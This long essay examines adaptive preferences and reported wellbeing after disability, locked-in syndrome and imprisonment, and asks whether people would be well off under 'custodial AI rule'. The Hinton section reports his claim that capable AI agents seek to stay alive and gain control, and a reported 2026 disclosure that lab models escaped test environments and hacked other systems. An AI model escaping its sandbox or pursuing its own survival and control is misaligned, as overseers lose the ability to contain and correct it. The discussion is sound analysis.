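# Adaptive preferences and reported wellbeing after a loss of freedom

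## The question and the measures it depends on

Adaptive preferences are preferences that people form in response to restricted options, so that they come to want, or at least settle for, what they can get. They matter to the study of wellbeing because some people who lose a freedom, such as the ability to walk or the liberty to leave a building, suffer at first and later describe themselves as satisfied. Psychologists use the term hedonic adaptation for the return of feelings or satisfaction towards their earlier level. People who agree on the facts about how far someone has adapted still disagree about whether the adaptation makes that person's life good again, which is partly a philosophical question.

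An invented case shows the pattern. A woman of forty, a keen hillwalker, damages her spinal cord in a road accident and can no longer walk. Before the accident she rated her satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10. In the year after it she sleeps badly, avoids her friends and rates it at 4. Five years later she has a desk job, drives an adapted car and sings in a choir, and she rates it at 7. She still cannot get up a hill or into many buildings in her town, but she says she no longer thinks about this much.

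The 7 may mean that she feels nearly as well as she did before. It may also mean that she has lowered her standard for a 7. This would be an example of response shift, a change in what a person's answer means because their standards, priorities or idea of a good life have changed. Even if she does feel well, part of the reason may be that she has stopped wanting what she cannot have. That would leave open whether her life is nearly as good as it was or she has only stopped minding the loss.

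### Life satisfaction and affect

Researchers who study wellbeing by questionnaire mostly ask about life satisfaction and affect. Life satisfaction is a person's rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Affect is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, publishes standard wordings for both. National statistical offices now largely measure life satisfaction the same way, and by 2023, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), close to 90% of OECD countries collected it in nationally representative household surveys.

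The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends measuring life satisfaction with the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD chose the words "these days" to draw out a considered judgement of how life is going, rather than the respondent's mood during the interview.

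To measure affect, the interviewer asks how the respondent felt the day before. The respondent rates how often they felt happy, worried, calm and sad, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). A longer version adds anger, joy, tiredness and stress, and asks whether the person smiled or laughed a lot. The period is short because people report their feelings most accurately over about a day.

The two measures can give different results for the same person. Someone in constant pain may give her life a 7, because her marriage is happy and her children are thriving, and also report that she was worried and seldom calm yesterday. A man who enjoys his days in front of the television may think he has done little with his life. The hillwalker's 7 is a judgement that depends on what she compares her life with. She might compare it with her life before the accident or with the lives of the other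 patients on her rehabilitation ward, and the number could differ a good deal between the two. Her answer to a question about how much of yesterday she felt sad depends less on such a comparison, though she still has to remember the day and turn it into a number.

That seems to make affect the better measure of recovery, but it is harder to use. Yesterday may have been an unusual day for any one person, so the OECD recommends its list of feelings only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, and preferably 5,000, in which unusual days average out. Few surveys reach 2,000 people who have recently lost the use of their legs. Researchers measuring affect in such a group must either take several readings from each person or accept a noisy result.

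The order of the questions also matters. The OECD advises interviewers to ask about life satisfaction near the start, and not straight after questions about health or money, because those can affect the answer. A paralysed woman may rate her life satisfaction lower if the interviewer asks about her medical history first.

The OECD also counts eudaimonia, the feeling that one is living well, as a component of subjective wellbeing. It includes whether people find what they do worthwhile and feel competent and autonomous. This seems more relevant to lost freedom than a general rating of life. But it is still a self-report, and a person can feel autonomous while someone else has the final say over everything she does.

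### What a panel study adds

Comparing disabled people with everyone else in a single survey can mislead about how much disability lowers life satisfaction, because people who become disabled may already have been poorer or lonelier than average, or in more dangerous work. Suppose, with invented figures, that disabled respondents average 6.3 for life satisfaction and the others 7.4. If the same disabled people averaged 6.8 before they became disabled, their scores have fallen by only 0.5, and the other 0.6 of the 1.1-point gap was there beforehand.

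A panel study is a survey that questions the same people year after year, so that researchers can compare the same person before and after an event. It gives the size of the fall and also its course over time, which is what a claim about recovery needs. Let B be a person's score before the loss, L the lowest score after it, and N the score some years later. The share of the fall that the person has made up is then

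(N − L) / (B − L).

For the hillwalker this is (7 − 4) / (8 − 4), or three quarters. She is three points better off than at her worst and one point worse off than before the accident. Both differences are accurate, so a writer can stress resilience by quoting the first or lasting harm by quoting the second.

The calculation depends heavily on B, the starting score. Many illnesses set in slowly, so a score from the year before the diagnosis may already be low, which makes the later recovery look more complete than it was. Satisfaction can also change with age and the state of the economy, independently of the loss. Researchers therefore try to use a starting score from several years before the loss and to compare people who suffered it with similar people who did not.

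Panels lose members over time. Some die, and those who move into a care home or go to prison are among the hardest to keep. If the unhappiest members leave, the panel's average wellbeing rises even though nobody has become happier. Those who stay may also mean different things by a 7 from one year to the next, even when interviewers ask the question in the same words.

A cheaper alternative to a panel survey is to ask people to recall how satisfied they were. The OECD offers an optional question, "Overall, how satisfied with your life were you one year ago?", and its earlier guidelines included a version that asked about five years ago. But people answer using their present standards and their present account of what happened to them, whereas a panel survey records the rating they gave at the time.

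### Custodial AI rule

The same puzzle arises about a possible future in which everyone has lost a freedom. Custodial AI rule is a condition in which AI systems keep people safe and provide for them but hold all decisive power over them. People living under it might choose their own work, friends and religion, but they could not overrule or remove the systems when they disagreed with them. The definition excludes an AI that carries out what people have decided, as well as one that neglects them. It leaves open whether people would enjoy the arrangement.

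The idea is more than fifty years old. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about an early mobile robot, quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on what could happen if computers gained control of a nation's economy or its nuclear defences. Minsky said that people might never get that control back, that they would survive at the computers' "sufferance", and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

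Minsky meant this as a warning. He and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that people had to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything essential to society's survival. He told Darrach that switching the computers off afterwards would not be a solution, because shutting down a system that runs a country's whole economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. Minsky later said the article misquoted his forecast of when machines would reach average human intelligence, which it gave as three to eight years, so its other quotations from him may not be exact either.

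*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) still opens with this remark, and goes on to argue that even a kind AI owner would leave people unfree. Sparrow observes that most people who worry about AI far more intelligent than humans ask how to make it care about human interests. They pay much less attention to the imbalance of power, which would remain even if it did.

Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has made a proposal of this kind. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he urged companies to build "maternal instincts" into AI, as Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). Hinton argues that any capable AI agent will soon acquire two subordinate goals: staying alive and getting more control. He concludes that people who try to dominate such a system will lose.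 He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, so he takes that as his model. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said in an interview that appears in Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (2026).

He has kept to this view. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems, Hinton told reporters that he did not believe people could keep control of such systems simply by outthinking them, according to Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026). On 20 October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he told his audience to think of AI systems as mothers, not assistants. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) also reported his answer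 to the objection that an AI able to rewrite its own code could delete the instinct. Hinton said that a mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer without it. He thinks designers should aim for an AI that feels the same way about its own code.

Hinton's proposal fits the definition of custodial AI rule, in a form where the ruler is very responsive to the people in its care. He might object to the word "rule", since in his picture the baby controls the mother, and the mother does get up when the baby cries. But the crying works only because she cares. If she stopped caring, the baby would have no other way to make her act, so she holds the decisive power throughout.

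Hinton does not offer the maternal proposal as an ideal either. At a conference in Toronto he described it as "the best I can do here, so far", and he has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, one of his slides there included the hope that AI would want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". A guardian could make people happy while doing little to help them realize their potential. The proposal also assumes that someone can build an AI with such motives, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for doing so.

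### From recovered scores to welfare under AI

If someone did find a method, a defender of the result could appeal to the research on disability and imprisonment. Hinton does not argue this way in the remarks above, but the inference is natural and has four steps.

1. People who lose a freedom recover their reported wellbeing. Their scores fall after the loss and then, over some years, return to or near the earlier level. The evidence comes in the sections on disability and on prison and other permanent restrictions.
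2. The reports track how people feel. A 7 given after the loss stands for much the same state of mind as a 7 given before it. The section on recovered scores and recovered feelings examines this.
3. How people feel settles how well off they are. If the hillwalker feels as good as she ever did, her life is going as well for her as it ever did, whatever she can no longer do. Three sections bear on this: those on adaptive preferences in Elster, Sen and Nussbaum, on when an adapted preference is a defect, and on capabilities, which are people's real opportunities to do or be something.
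4. So people content under custodial AI rule would be well off. The sections on contented people under such rule, and on measuring welfare when the ruler can shape the answers, take up this conclusion.

The claim about recovery gives a reason to expect that people would become content under an AI guardian, but it does not show that contented people are well off. For that, the defender needs the claims about what the reports measure and how far feelings determine whether someone is well off. A person could doubt that most people recover fully and still hold that those who do are well off, or could accept that the hillwalker feels as good as ever but deny that her life is as good as it was. The OECD's framework counts people's reports of their own wellbeing as only one component of wellbeing, alongside others such as income, health, knowledge and skills, safety and social connections.

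The conclusion also assumes that people under an AI guardian would resemble the people in the studies, which the first three steps do not establish. The hillwalker lives among people who can walk, so she and they can see what she has lost, and she can campaign for ramps. She has no reason to think that an interviewer who asks how satisfied she is controls her food, home or medical care. Under custodial AI rule, everyone would have lost the same freedom, and the systems in charge might also conduct the interviews.

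## How far reported wellbeing recovers after disability

The belief that reported wellbeing recovers almost completely after disability owes much to a small American study. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with 22 people who had not won, and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. It tested the theory that people judge their lives by what they have grown used to. The theory predicts that lottery winners soon take the money for granted, and that paralysed people stop comparing their lives with the time when they could walk.

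The winners were slightly happier than the comparison group, but with so few people the difference could easily have been chance. They took less pleasure in everyday events. The accident victims were less happy than the comparison group, and chance was unlikely to explain the difference. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the study did not find that the victims scored the same as everyone else, though later writers have often described it that way.

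The mistake appeared as early as 1984, when the psychologist Ed Diener wrote in an influential article that "Lottery winners are no happier, and quadriplegics no less happy, than normal controls" (quoted in Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, a 2026 review chapter). Lumen Learning's *Happiness and Flow*, an online textbook lesson, cites the study alongside the claim that people eventually return to their original level of happiness. The study's abstract may have contributed to the mistake. It gives the winners' result but leaves out the victims' lower scores, mentioning only that the victims idealised their past, which "did not help their present happiness". The victims were also less unhappy than most people would have guessed, and authors copying from one another can easily change "less unhappy than expected" to "not unhappy".

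The scores do not show how far the victims had recovered, because Brickman and his colleagues had no ratings from before the accidents. Victims who idealised their past could not reliably rate their earlier wellbeing from memory.

### Separating the fall from the recovery

An invented example shows why a panel study of recovery also needs a comparison group. Suppose researchers follow 100 people who become disabled and a comparison group of 100 similar people who do not. Both groups average 7.0 out of 10 in life satisfaction beforehand. In the year the disability begins, the disabled group falls to 5.8 and the comparison group stays at 7.0. Five years later, the disabled group has risen to 6.2, while the comparison group, also five years older, has fallen to 6.8.

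The disabled group has regained 0.4 of the 1.2 points it lost, or a third. But its members would probably have lost 0.2 points over those years anyway. Measured by the gap between the groups, which has narrowed from 1.2 points to 0.6, they have recovered half. A researcher who surveyed both groups only in the fifth year would find the 0.6-point gap, but could not tell whether the disabled group's reported wellbeing had fallen by 1.2 points and recovered half of that, or had fallen by 0.6 and stayed there.

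People in a panel survey become disabled in different years and at different ages, and some lose their income or marriage at the same time. Researchers therefore use regression, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one factor while accounting for others. Many use a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with themselves in other years. This prevents lifelong gloominess from making disability look worse than it is, because the gloominess was also present before the disability.

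### Little, partial and full recovery

In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas published a study of disability based on two national panel surveys, the German Socio-Economic Panel and the British Household Panel Survey. He followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after, and 272 British people for about three and a half years before and five years after. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which would be roughly half a point to 1.6 points on the British survey's scale of 1 to 7. Lucas found that they regained little of it. *Adaptation To Disability* (Ta, 2019) reports that Lucas and two colleagues later found much the same in a Swiss panel.

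The economists Oswald and Powdthavee used the same British survey and found a good deal of recovery. They looked at people who described themselves as too sick or disabled to work, and classed them as moderately disabled if they could still do housework, climb stairs, dress themselves and walk for ten minutes, and severely disabled if they could not do at least one of these things.

The simplest result covers 61 people with at least five consecutive years of scores. Their average satisfaction was about 4.8 in the two years before they became disabled, 3.7 in the year it happened and 4.1 two years later. By then they had regained 0.4 of the 1.1 points they lost, or 36%. The few people disabled by an accident lost nearly 2 points and regained slightly more than half of that in the same time. Both sets of averages are imprecise because the groups are small.

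For their main estimate the economists used the whole sample and this equation:

satisfaction = a₀ + a₁D + a₂P + a₃(D × P) + other influences

D is 1 if the person is disabled this year and 0 if not. P is the share of the previous three years that the person spent disabled. The effect of disability is a₁ for someone newly disabled (D = 1, P = 0) and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ for someone who has also been disabled for all of the previous three years (D = 1, P = 1). If the second figure is less negative than the first, people have adapted. In the fixed-effects model, the effect of moderate disability was −0.407 at the start and about −0.20 after three years (−0.407 − 0.055 + 0.266), so about half of the loss had gone. For severe disability, the loss shrank by roughly a third, from 0.60 points to about 0.41.

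In *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, Pagán-Rodríguez (2010) studied men aged 21 to 58 between 1984 and 2006, using the same German panel as Lucas. He also used a fixed-effects model, but while Lucas had found little recovery, he found that disabled men eventually returned to the satisfaction of men who had not become disabled. According to Ta's literature review, this took six or more years of continuous disability. Oswald and Powdthavee had also checked their British result against the same German survey and found partial recovery there.

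Ta, an economist at the University of Sheffield, used data from 2009 to 2018 from a newer British survey, the UK Household Longitudinal Study. She counted people as disabled if they reported any long-standing physical or mental impairment, illness or disability, and then looked separately at those whose physical or emotional problems limited what they did. In her main sample, she found no recovery in satisfaction after three years or more for any of these groups. The estimates below are in points on a scale from 1 to 7, so −0.41 means that disability lowers satisfaction by 0.41 points.

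| Sample and method | At onset | After three years or more | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oswald and Powdthavee: moderate, fixed effects | −0.41 | −0.20 | about 50% |
| Same study: severe, fixed effects | −0.60 | −0.41 | about 30% |
| Same study: severe, fixed effects, only people in every wave | −0.64 | −0.23 | over 60% |
| Same study: moderate, random effects | −0.63 | −0.77 | none |
| Same study: severe, random effects | −0.96 | −1.06 | none |
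| Ta: any disability | −0.10 | −0.09 | none that she could detect |
| Same study: physical disability | −0.15 | −0.19 | none |
| Same study: mental disability | −0.28 | −0.29 | none |
| Same study: any disability, only people whose score fell from the year before | −1.35 | −0.88 | about 35% |

### Why overlapping data gave different answers

Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that their disagreement with Lucas is mostly about method. His models were closer to random-effects models, which also draw on differences between people. When Oswald and Powdthavee ran a random-effects model on their own data, the recovery disappeared. In that model, people who had been disabled for the previous three years but no longer were scored about 0.65 points below otherwise similar people. In the fixed-effects model, the same history was associated with a score only about 0.06 points lower. The likely reason is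 that people with long histories of disability tend to be less satisfied for other lasting reasons, such as temperament, and some of this shows up in a random-effects model as a failure to recover.

That is a good reason to prefer the fixed-effects figures, but it may not settle the dispute with Lucas. He had several years of scores for the same people from before their disability, which should have revealed anyone who was always dissatisfied. Oswald and Powdthavee admitted that they could not fully explain the difference.

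The surveys also differ in whom they count as disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee counted only people who were out of work because of their condition. Ta also includes people with a chronic illness who have a job or have retired. In her data, the broad question yields 124,417 yearly reports of disability, and the older question about work yields 12,789. Because her sample includes so many mild conditions, the average fall in satisfaction is only a tenth of a point, which leaves little to recover from. About half of her observations show no fall when the disability began. A survey could therefore find many disabled people nearly as satisfied as before without any of them having adapted, because their satisfaction had never dropped.

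Another problem is Pagán-Rodríguez's definition of disability, which included every man who rated his satisfaction with his own health at 2 or less out of 10. A man in very low spirits might rate both his health and his life poorly, and so enter the sample in an unusually bad year. His satisfaction with life would then rise somewhat even if he had not adapted. This probably does not explain the whole result, because the long-term estimates come from men who continued to meet the definition. Their satisfaction with their health also stayed about 1.8 points lower than before, while their satisfaction with life recovered.

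A similar effect almost certainly inflates the recovery in the last row of the table. Ta selected people whose life satisfaction had fallen, reasoning that nobody else had anything to recover from. But people's answers vary from year to year, so a group selected because their scores just dropped will include many who happened to be having a bad week, and most of them will give a higher score the next time. When Ta compared the score at onset with the average of all earlier years instead of the year before, the estimated recovery rose from about 35% to over 80%. A good check would be to select non-disabled people whose scores had dropped and see how far their scores recovered over the same period.

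In the older British survey, people's scores were already low before they became disabled. In a draft of their paper, Oswald and Powdthavee (2005) plotted satisfaction for 200 people with at least three years of scores. Satisfaction fell from just over 4.2 in the year before disability to 3.9, then rose to nearly 4.1 a year later, recovering more than half of a small loss. But people who never reported a disability averaged 5.3, and those who were disabled throughout averaged 4.3. In the year before they became disabled, the 200 were about as dissatisfied as people who had been disabled all along. Some had probably been getting ill for years. A return to 4.2 would count as a full recovery by the formula but still leave them more than a point below people who never reported a disability.

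The researchers also mean slightly different things by full recovery. Ta follows a common convention in which recovery counts as full when the estimated effect of a long-standing disability is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This can happen because people feel better, or because so few people in the panel have been disabled for that long that the estimate is imprecise. Among people who became disabled between 16 and 44, the effect went from −0.143 points at onset to −0.071 after three years or more. Ta calls this full adaptation in her discussion and partial adaptation in her abstract. The standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) is 0.06, so the true recovery could be anything from none to complete. Pagán-Rodríguez's result is firmer, since the plain averages for about 200 men he followed over several years also return to their earlier level.

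Dropout from the panel could also have inflated the estimated recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee found that neither becoming disabled nor being dissatisfied made people significantly more likely to drop out the next year. To make sure that people who passed through the panel briefly were not driving the result, they repeated the analysis with only people who had answered in every wave. The estimated recovery from severe disability rose from about 30% to over 60%. But people who answer every year for eight years may be the ones who cope best, so the lower figure seems safer as an estimate for disabled people in general.

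Recovery depends partly on how severe the disability is. In later work that Ta reviews, Powdthavee found that mildly disabled people regained their satisfaction with their housing, partner, social life and leisure within two years, and with their health and income within three. Severely disabled people had not adapted after four years. Personality may matter too. Boyce and Wood found some recovery after four years, which was faster and more complete in people who had scored as agreeable on a personality test before they became disabled.

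### Ageing, worsening health and the present estimate

Many people in Lucas's panels were old. The Replication Index chapter argues that for some of them, disability was part of a general decline that ended in death, so we shouldn't expect their satisfaction to rise again. A person whose legs weaken every year has to adapt to a new loss each time, so her scores may stay flat even if she adapts well to each one.

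To separate the two, researchers need to measure both how severe a disability is and how long a person has had it. *Can time heal all wounds?* (de Hond, Bakx and Versteegh, 2018) measured both, using a survey of people over 50 in 18 European countries and Israel. It followed 5,341 people, with an average age of 72, who developed lasting difficulties with tasks such as shopping, cooking a hot meal or managing money. Each additional difficulty lowered life satisfaction, but among people with the same number of difficulties, those who had lived with them longer were more satisfied.

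A rough calculation from their estimates suggests that, for someone with an average number of difficulties (two or three), about 30% of the loss had gone after two to five and a half years, and nearly all of it had gone later. The later figure should be treated with caution because it includes only people who survived and stayed well enough to take part. Respondents' ratings of their own health showed no recovery, which matches what Pagán-Rodríguez found in younger men. This finding bears on whether disabled people come to use the satisfaction scale differently, a question discussed two sections later.

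*Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) is a newer study of more than 3,500 people from the same European survey who had developed difficulty with basic activities of daily living. It separates people whose difficulties persisted from those whose difficulties passed, because someone who regains the use of her legs has not adapted to losing it. Life satisfaction, depressive symptoms and eudaimonic wellbeing all worsened substantially at onset, so the initial damage extends beyond how people rate their lives when asked.

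The best current estimate is that people recover partially, on average. Those whose disability stops them working seem to regain between a third and a half of the satisfaction they lost within about three years. People of working age whose condition is stable may regain most of it after five or six years, while those with severe or worsening conditions may regain very little. These studies don't support a general rule that people return to their old level, so someone who uses disability as evidence that people would be content under an AI guardian can rely on full recovery only for some groups.

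The chapter on Replication Index suggests that "disability" is too broad a category for any single figure to cover. A young man who loses a leg and gets a good prosthesis can rebuild his life around new aims, whereas an older woman with progressive multiple sclerosis may have to give up each new aim in turn. The chapter also reports that, among people with spinal cord injuries, having enough to live on and feeling healthy predict satisfaction much better than the extent of paralysis does. Those who have lost the use of all four limbs are about as satisfied as those who have lost only the use of their legs.

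The same chapter describes a 2014 study by Bogart, which found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied than people who had acquired one. The time since the disability began made less difference than whether it was present from birth. Even people who had acquired their disability decades earlier were less satisfied than those born with one. According to the chapter, people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, while the others have to revise an idea they already hold. If this is right, a generation born under custodial AI rule might be content for a different reason from the generation that lost its power, and studies of recovery would be a poor guide to the later generation's contentment.

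### Locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome is the most extreme case of lost movement. Damage to the brainstem leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many patients can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. With good care, they can live for decades.

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to fill in a questionnaire, and 91 (54%) replied. Of these, 47 reported being happy and 18 unhappy, according to *Locked-In and Happy* (2011), a blog post about the survey. News reports often gave the share of happy patients as 72%, which is 47 of the 65 people whom the researchers could place in one group or the other.

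Nobody knows how the remaining 103 people felt. The share of those invited who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 were unhappy, to 89%, if all were happy. Neither extreme is likely, but people in despair may well be less inclined to spend hours blinking out answers to a questionnaire, and those who answer through a carer may not want the carer to know how bad things are. The invitation went only to members of an association, who may have had more support than other patients. According to AFP's *'Locked-in' patients happier than thought* (2011), two thirds of those who replied had a partner and lived at home, and 70% were religious.

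The survey also used an unusual scale. According to HealthDay's *Majority of Locked-In Syndrome Patients Happy*, patients rated the best period of their life before the syndrome +5 and the worst −5, then placed their present wellbeing between the two. This relates each score to the patient's own life, but it does not measure recovery. A man who would have rated an ordinary year before the syndrome +3 and now answers +1 is still on the happy side of the scale, although he has lost two points. The scale also differs between patients, since −5 might represent a war for one and a divorce for another.

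Other answers were less positive. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a later article, notes that 82% of the respondents were satisfied with their personal relationships, but only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their part in social life. While 7% wished for euthanasia, 58% said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. A person can be glad to be alive and still not want to be resuscitated, and many contented old people feel this way. Still, the 58% makes it hard to believe that most patients have regained everything in their old lives except movement.

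Patients who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have refused treatment and died sooner. Distinguishing these explanations requires following the same patients over time. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) reports on 39 people surveyed in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, and how disabled they were in 2007 did not predict how they felt in 2013. This makes it less likely that patients' happiness is only temporary. But the study covers only people who survived those six years and answered both surveys, and it began after they developed the syndrome, so it cannot show how far their wellbeing initially fell.

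Relatives and carers still tend to assume that life with locked-in syndrome is worse than patients report, according to the research review *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023). Disabled people often object when outsiders discount what they report. Bruno and her colleagues concluded that doctors should tell new patients that with proper care they have a considerable chance of regaining a happy life. They also said doctors should treat a request for assisted suicide as valid only once the patient's wellbeing has had time to settle, which could take up to a year. The survey supports telling patients that many people in their position describe themselves as happy, but it cannot be used to estimate a new patient's chance of becoming one of them.

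## Reported wellbeing in prison and under permanent restrictions

Prison takes away legal freedoms that disability usually leaves intact. Other people decide when a prisoner eats, works, sleeps and sees his children, and they also feed and house him. In these respects prison resembles custodial AI rule more closely than paralysis does, although prison is also a punishment and often frightening.

### The claim that prisoners adapt

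Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2009), in *Happiness and Punishment*, argued that prisoners adapt to much of prison life. Their wellbeing drops when they arrive and they expect it to stay low, but it rises as they adjust. The three American law professors were mainly interested in sentencing. Courts make a punishment harsher mostly by making it longer, which works as intended only if each extra year adds a similar amount of suffering.

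Suppose, with invented figures, that prison lowers someone's wellbeing by 3 points in the first year, 2 in the second and 1 in every year after that. The total loss is then 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 points over a five-year sentence and 13 points over a ten-year sentence. Doubling the length of the sentence increases the total loss by only about 60%.

Bronsteen and colleagues thought, however, that people adapt poorly to some losses that persist after release, such as the loss of a marriage, a job or their health. Even a short time in prison can cause these losses, so a short sentence could do much of the lasting damage of a long one.

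In 1985, MacKenzie and Goodstein compared two groups of prisoners serving long sentences. One group had served 1.3 years on average and the other 10.3. The newer prisoners reported more anxiety, depression and stress-related illness. But the groups were made up of different people, so those who had served longer may have been calmer from the start.

In a Canadian study, Edward Zamble and Frank Porporino interviewed the same men repeatedly. In their first month in prison, most of the men were depressed or anxious. Three months later, the number who were depressed or highly anxious had fallen by nearly a third. After another year the men reported even less distress, though still more than a random sample of released prisoners did. The men interviewed six years later had improved further, and their scores on at least one scale were within the normal range. Their ratings of their own quality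 of life rose from 32.2 to 42.0 out of 100, but so few men took part that chance could explain the rise.

This is good evidence that the first weeks are the worst. It is much weaker evidence that prisoners return to their earlier wellbeing, because the interviews began after the men arrived in prison, so there is no score from before the loss. The first month also comes soon after a trial, when men have other reasons to be distressed, some of which pass whether or not they get used to prison. Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge that the men's living conditions may also have improved over the years, and a prisoner who feels better because he moved to a quieter wing has not necessarily adapted.

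### Life satisfaction among imprisoned fathers

Wildeman, Turney and Schnittker (2014), in *The Hedonic Consequences of Punishment Revisited*, had earlier scores for the men they studied and a large comparison group. They used the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which followed nearly 5,000 mostly unmarried parents in 20 large American cities after the birth of a child. When the children were five, 3,145 of the fathers rated their satisfaction with their lives from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). Of these fathers, 204 were interviewed in prison or in jail, which holds people awaiting trial or serving short sentences. Another 349 were free but had been incarcerated in the previous two years.

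| Father's situation when the child was five | Number of men | Satisfaction two years earlier | Satisfaction now |
|---|---|---|---|
| In prison or jail | 204 | 2.72 | 2.52 |
| Free, but inside during the past two years | 349 | 3.01 | 3.13 |
| Neither | 2,592 | 3.34 | 3.36 |

The men in prison were 0.83 points less satisfied, on average, than the men in the bottom row. Much of that gap already existed two years earlier, so Wildeman and colleagues adjusted for the men's earlier satisfaction and for many other differences, including impulsiveness, drug use, depression, work and relationships. The gap shrank to 0.52 points. It was 0.47 in a fixed-effects model and between 0.58 and 0.65 with three matching methods, which compare prisoners with free men who had a similar predicted chance of going to prison. Half a point is about a sixth of the scale's range.

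For men who had been released, most of the 0.22-point gap disappeared after adjustment. Adjusting for background differences such as age, race and education removed about 40% of it, and adding impulsiveness, domestic violence, drug use and earlier imprisonment removed nearly another 30%. These fathers were dissatisfied in prison and seemed to recover once they left, the reverse of what Bronsteen and his colleagues expected. They thought prison would become bearable and that its aftermath would do the lasting harm.

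Wildeman and colleagues also asked why prison made the men less satisfied. Changes in income, relationships, fatherhood and health over the two years accounted for only about 15% of the effect. They attributed the rest to what the sociologist Gresham Sykes called the pains of imprisonment, such as the loss of liberty, autonomy, safety and sexual relationships. This inference is reasonable, but they reached it by elimination. The survey had no questions about life in prison, so they could not separate the effect of losing liberty from the effects of bad food or fear of other prisoners.

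The unadjusted averages in the table show a smaller drop in satisfaction than the adjusted estimates. The imprisoned men's average was only 0.2 points lower than two years before. Of these men, 74 had become less satisfied and 55 more satisfied, and most of the remaining 75 presumably gave the same answer twice, which is easy on a four-point scale. One possible reason for the small drop is that 93% of the men had already been in prison or jail by the time of the earlier interview, and some may have been there when they answered it. Their earlier scores would then already have been low, and comparing averages would understate how much prison reduced their satisfaction.

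The 55 men whose satisfaction rose had averaged less than 1.8 at the earlier interview, and more than half of them had shown signs of major depression. Wildeman and colleagues attribute the rise to this low starting point, which left little room for decline, rather than to resilience. Some of the rise may also be a chance rebound from an unusually low answer, as in Ta's disability sample. For the same reason, some of the 74 who had started high would probably have given lower answers later even if they had stayed free.

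A bigger limitation is that the survey did not record how long each man had been in prison. Suppose satisfaction fell by 0.8 points for new arrivals and by only 0.2 for men who had been there for years. With equal numbers of each, the average fall would be 0.5, close to what Wildeman and colleagues found. Their result is therefore compatible with a good deal of adaptation in prison. They accept that prisoners' distress falls with time, but their data can't support their conclusion that judges have no need to allow for adaptation.

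The studies also measured different things. Zamble and Porporino asked mostly about depression and anxiety, which are closer to affect, while the American survey measured life satisfaction. Most likely, distress falls a good deal after the first months, but prisoners on average remain clearly less satisfied with their lives than they would be outside.

The evidence on release is weaker. More than a third of the fathers in the original study did not take part when their children were five, and those who did were better off than the rest. Released men who had become homeless or returned to heavy drug use were probably among the hardest to find.

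Legal scholar David Gray, and separately Dan Markel and his colleagues, have argued that the severity of a punishment should not depend on how the punished person feels about it. On this objective view, a prisoner who grows content in his cell has lost as much liberty as one who never does.

### From the first weeks to the later years of a life sentence

*Changes in subjective wellbeing of prisoners on remand* (Bloem, Bulten and Verkes, 2019) followed prisoners in the Netherlands from the day they entered a remand prison. The prisoners marked their wellbeing on a line at admission, and again after four and eight weeks. On average, their wellbeing fell directly after admission and then rose. But it improved at once for older prisoners, people who had been unemployed or had housing problems, and people with drug or alcohol disorders.

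A homeless man with a drinking problem who enters a Dutch prison gets a bed and regular meals, and loses a freedom that may have been of little benefit to him. Wildeman and colleagues review research finding that American prisoners also have lower death rates than similar men outside and take their medication more consistently. So wellbeing can rise in prison without adaptation, because some prisoners' circumstances improve. This may be the best evidence in favour of a kind custodian, but it comes from people whose lives in freedom were going badly.

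Eight weeks is too short to show what happens to people who spend most of their adult lives in prison. Hulley, Crewe and Wright (2015), in *Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment*, surveyed 294 men in 16 English prisons who were serving life sentences for murder. All were sentenced at 25 or younger and had to serve at least 15 years before they could be considered for release. The researchers also held long interviews with 126 men, most of whom had completed the survey.

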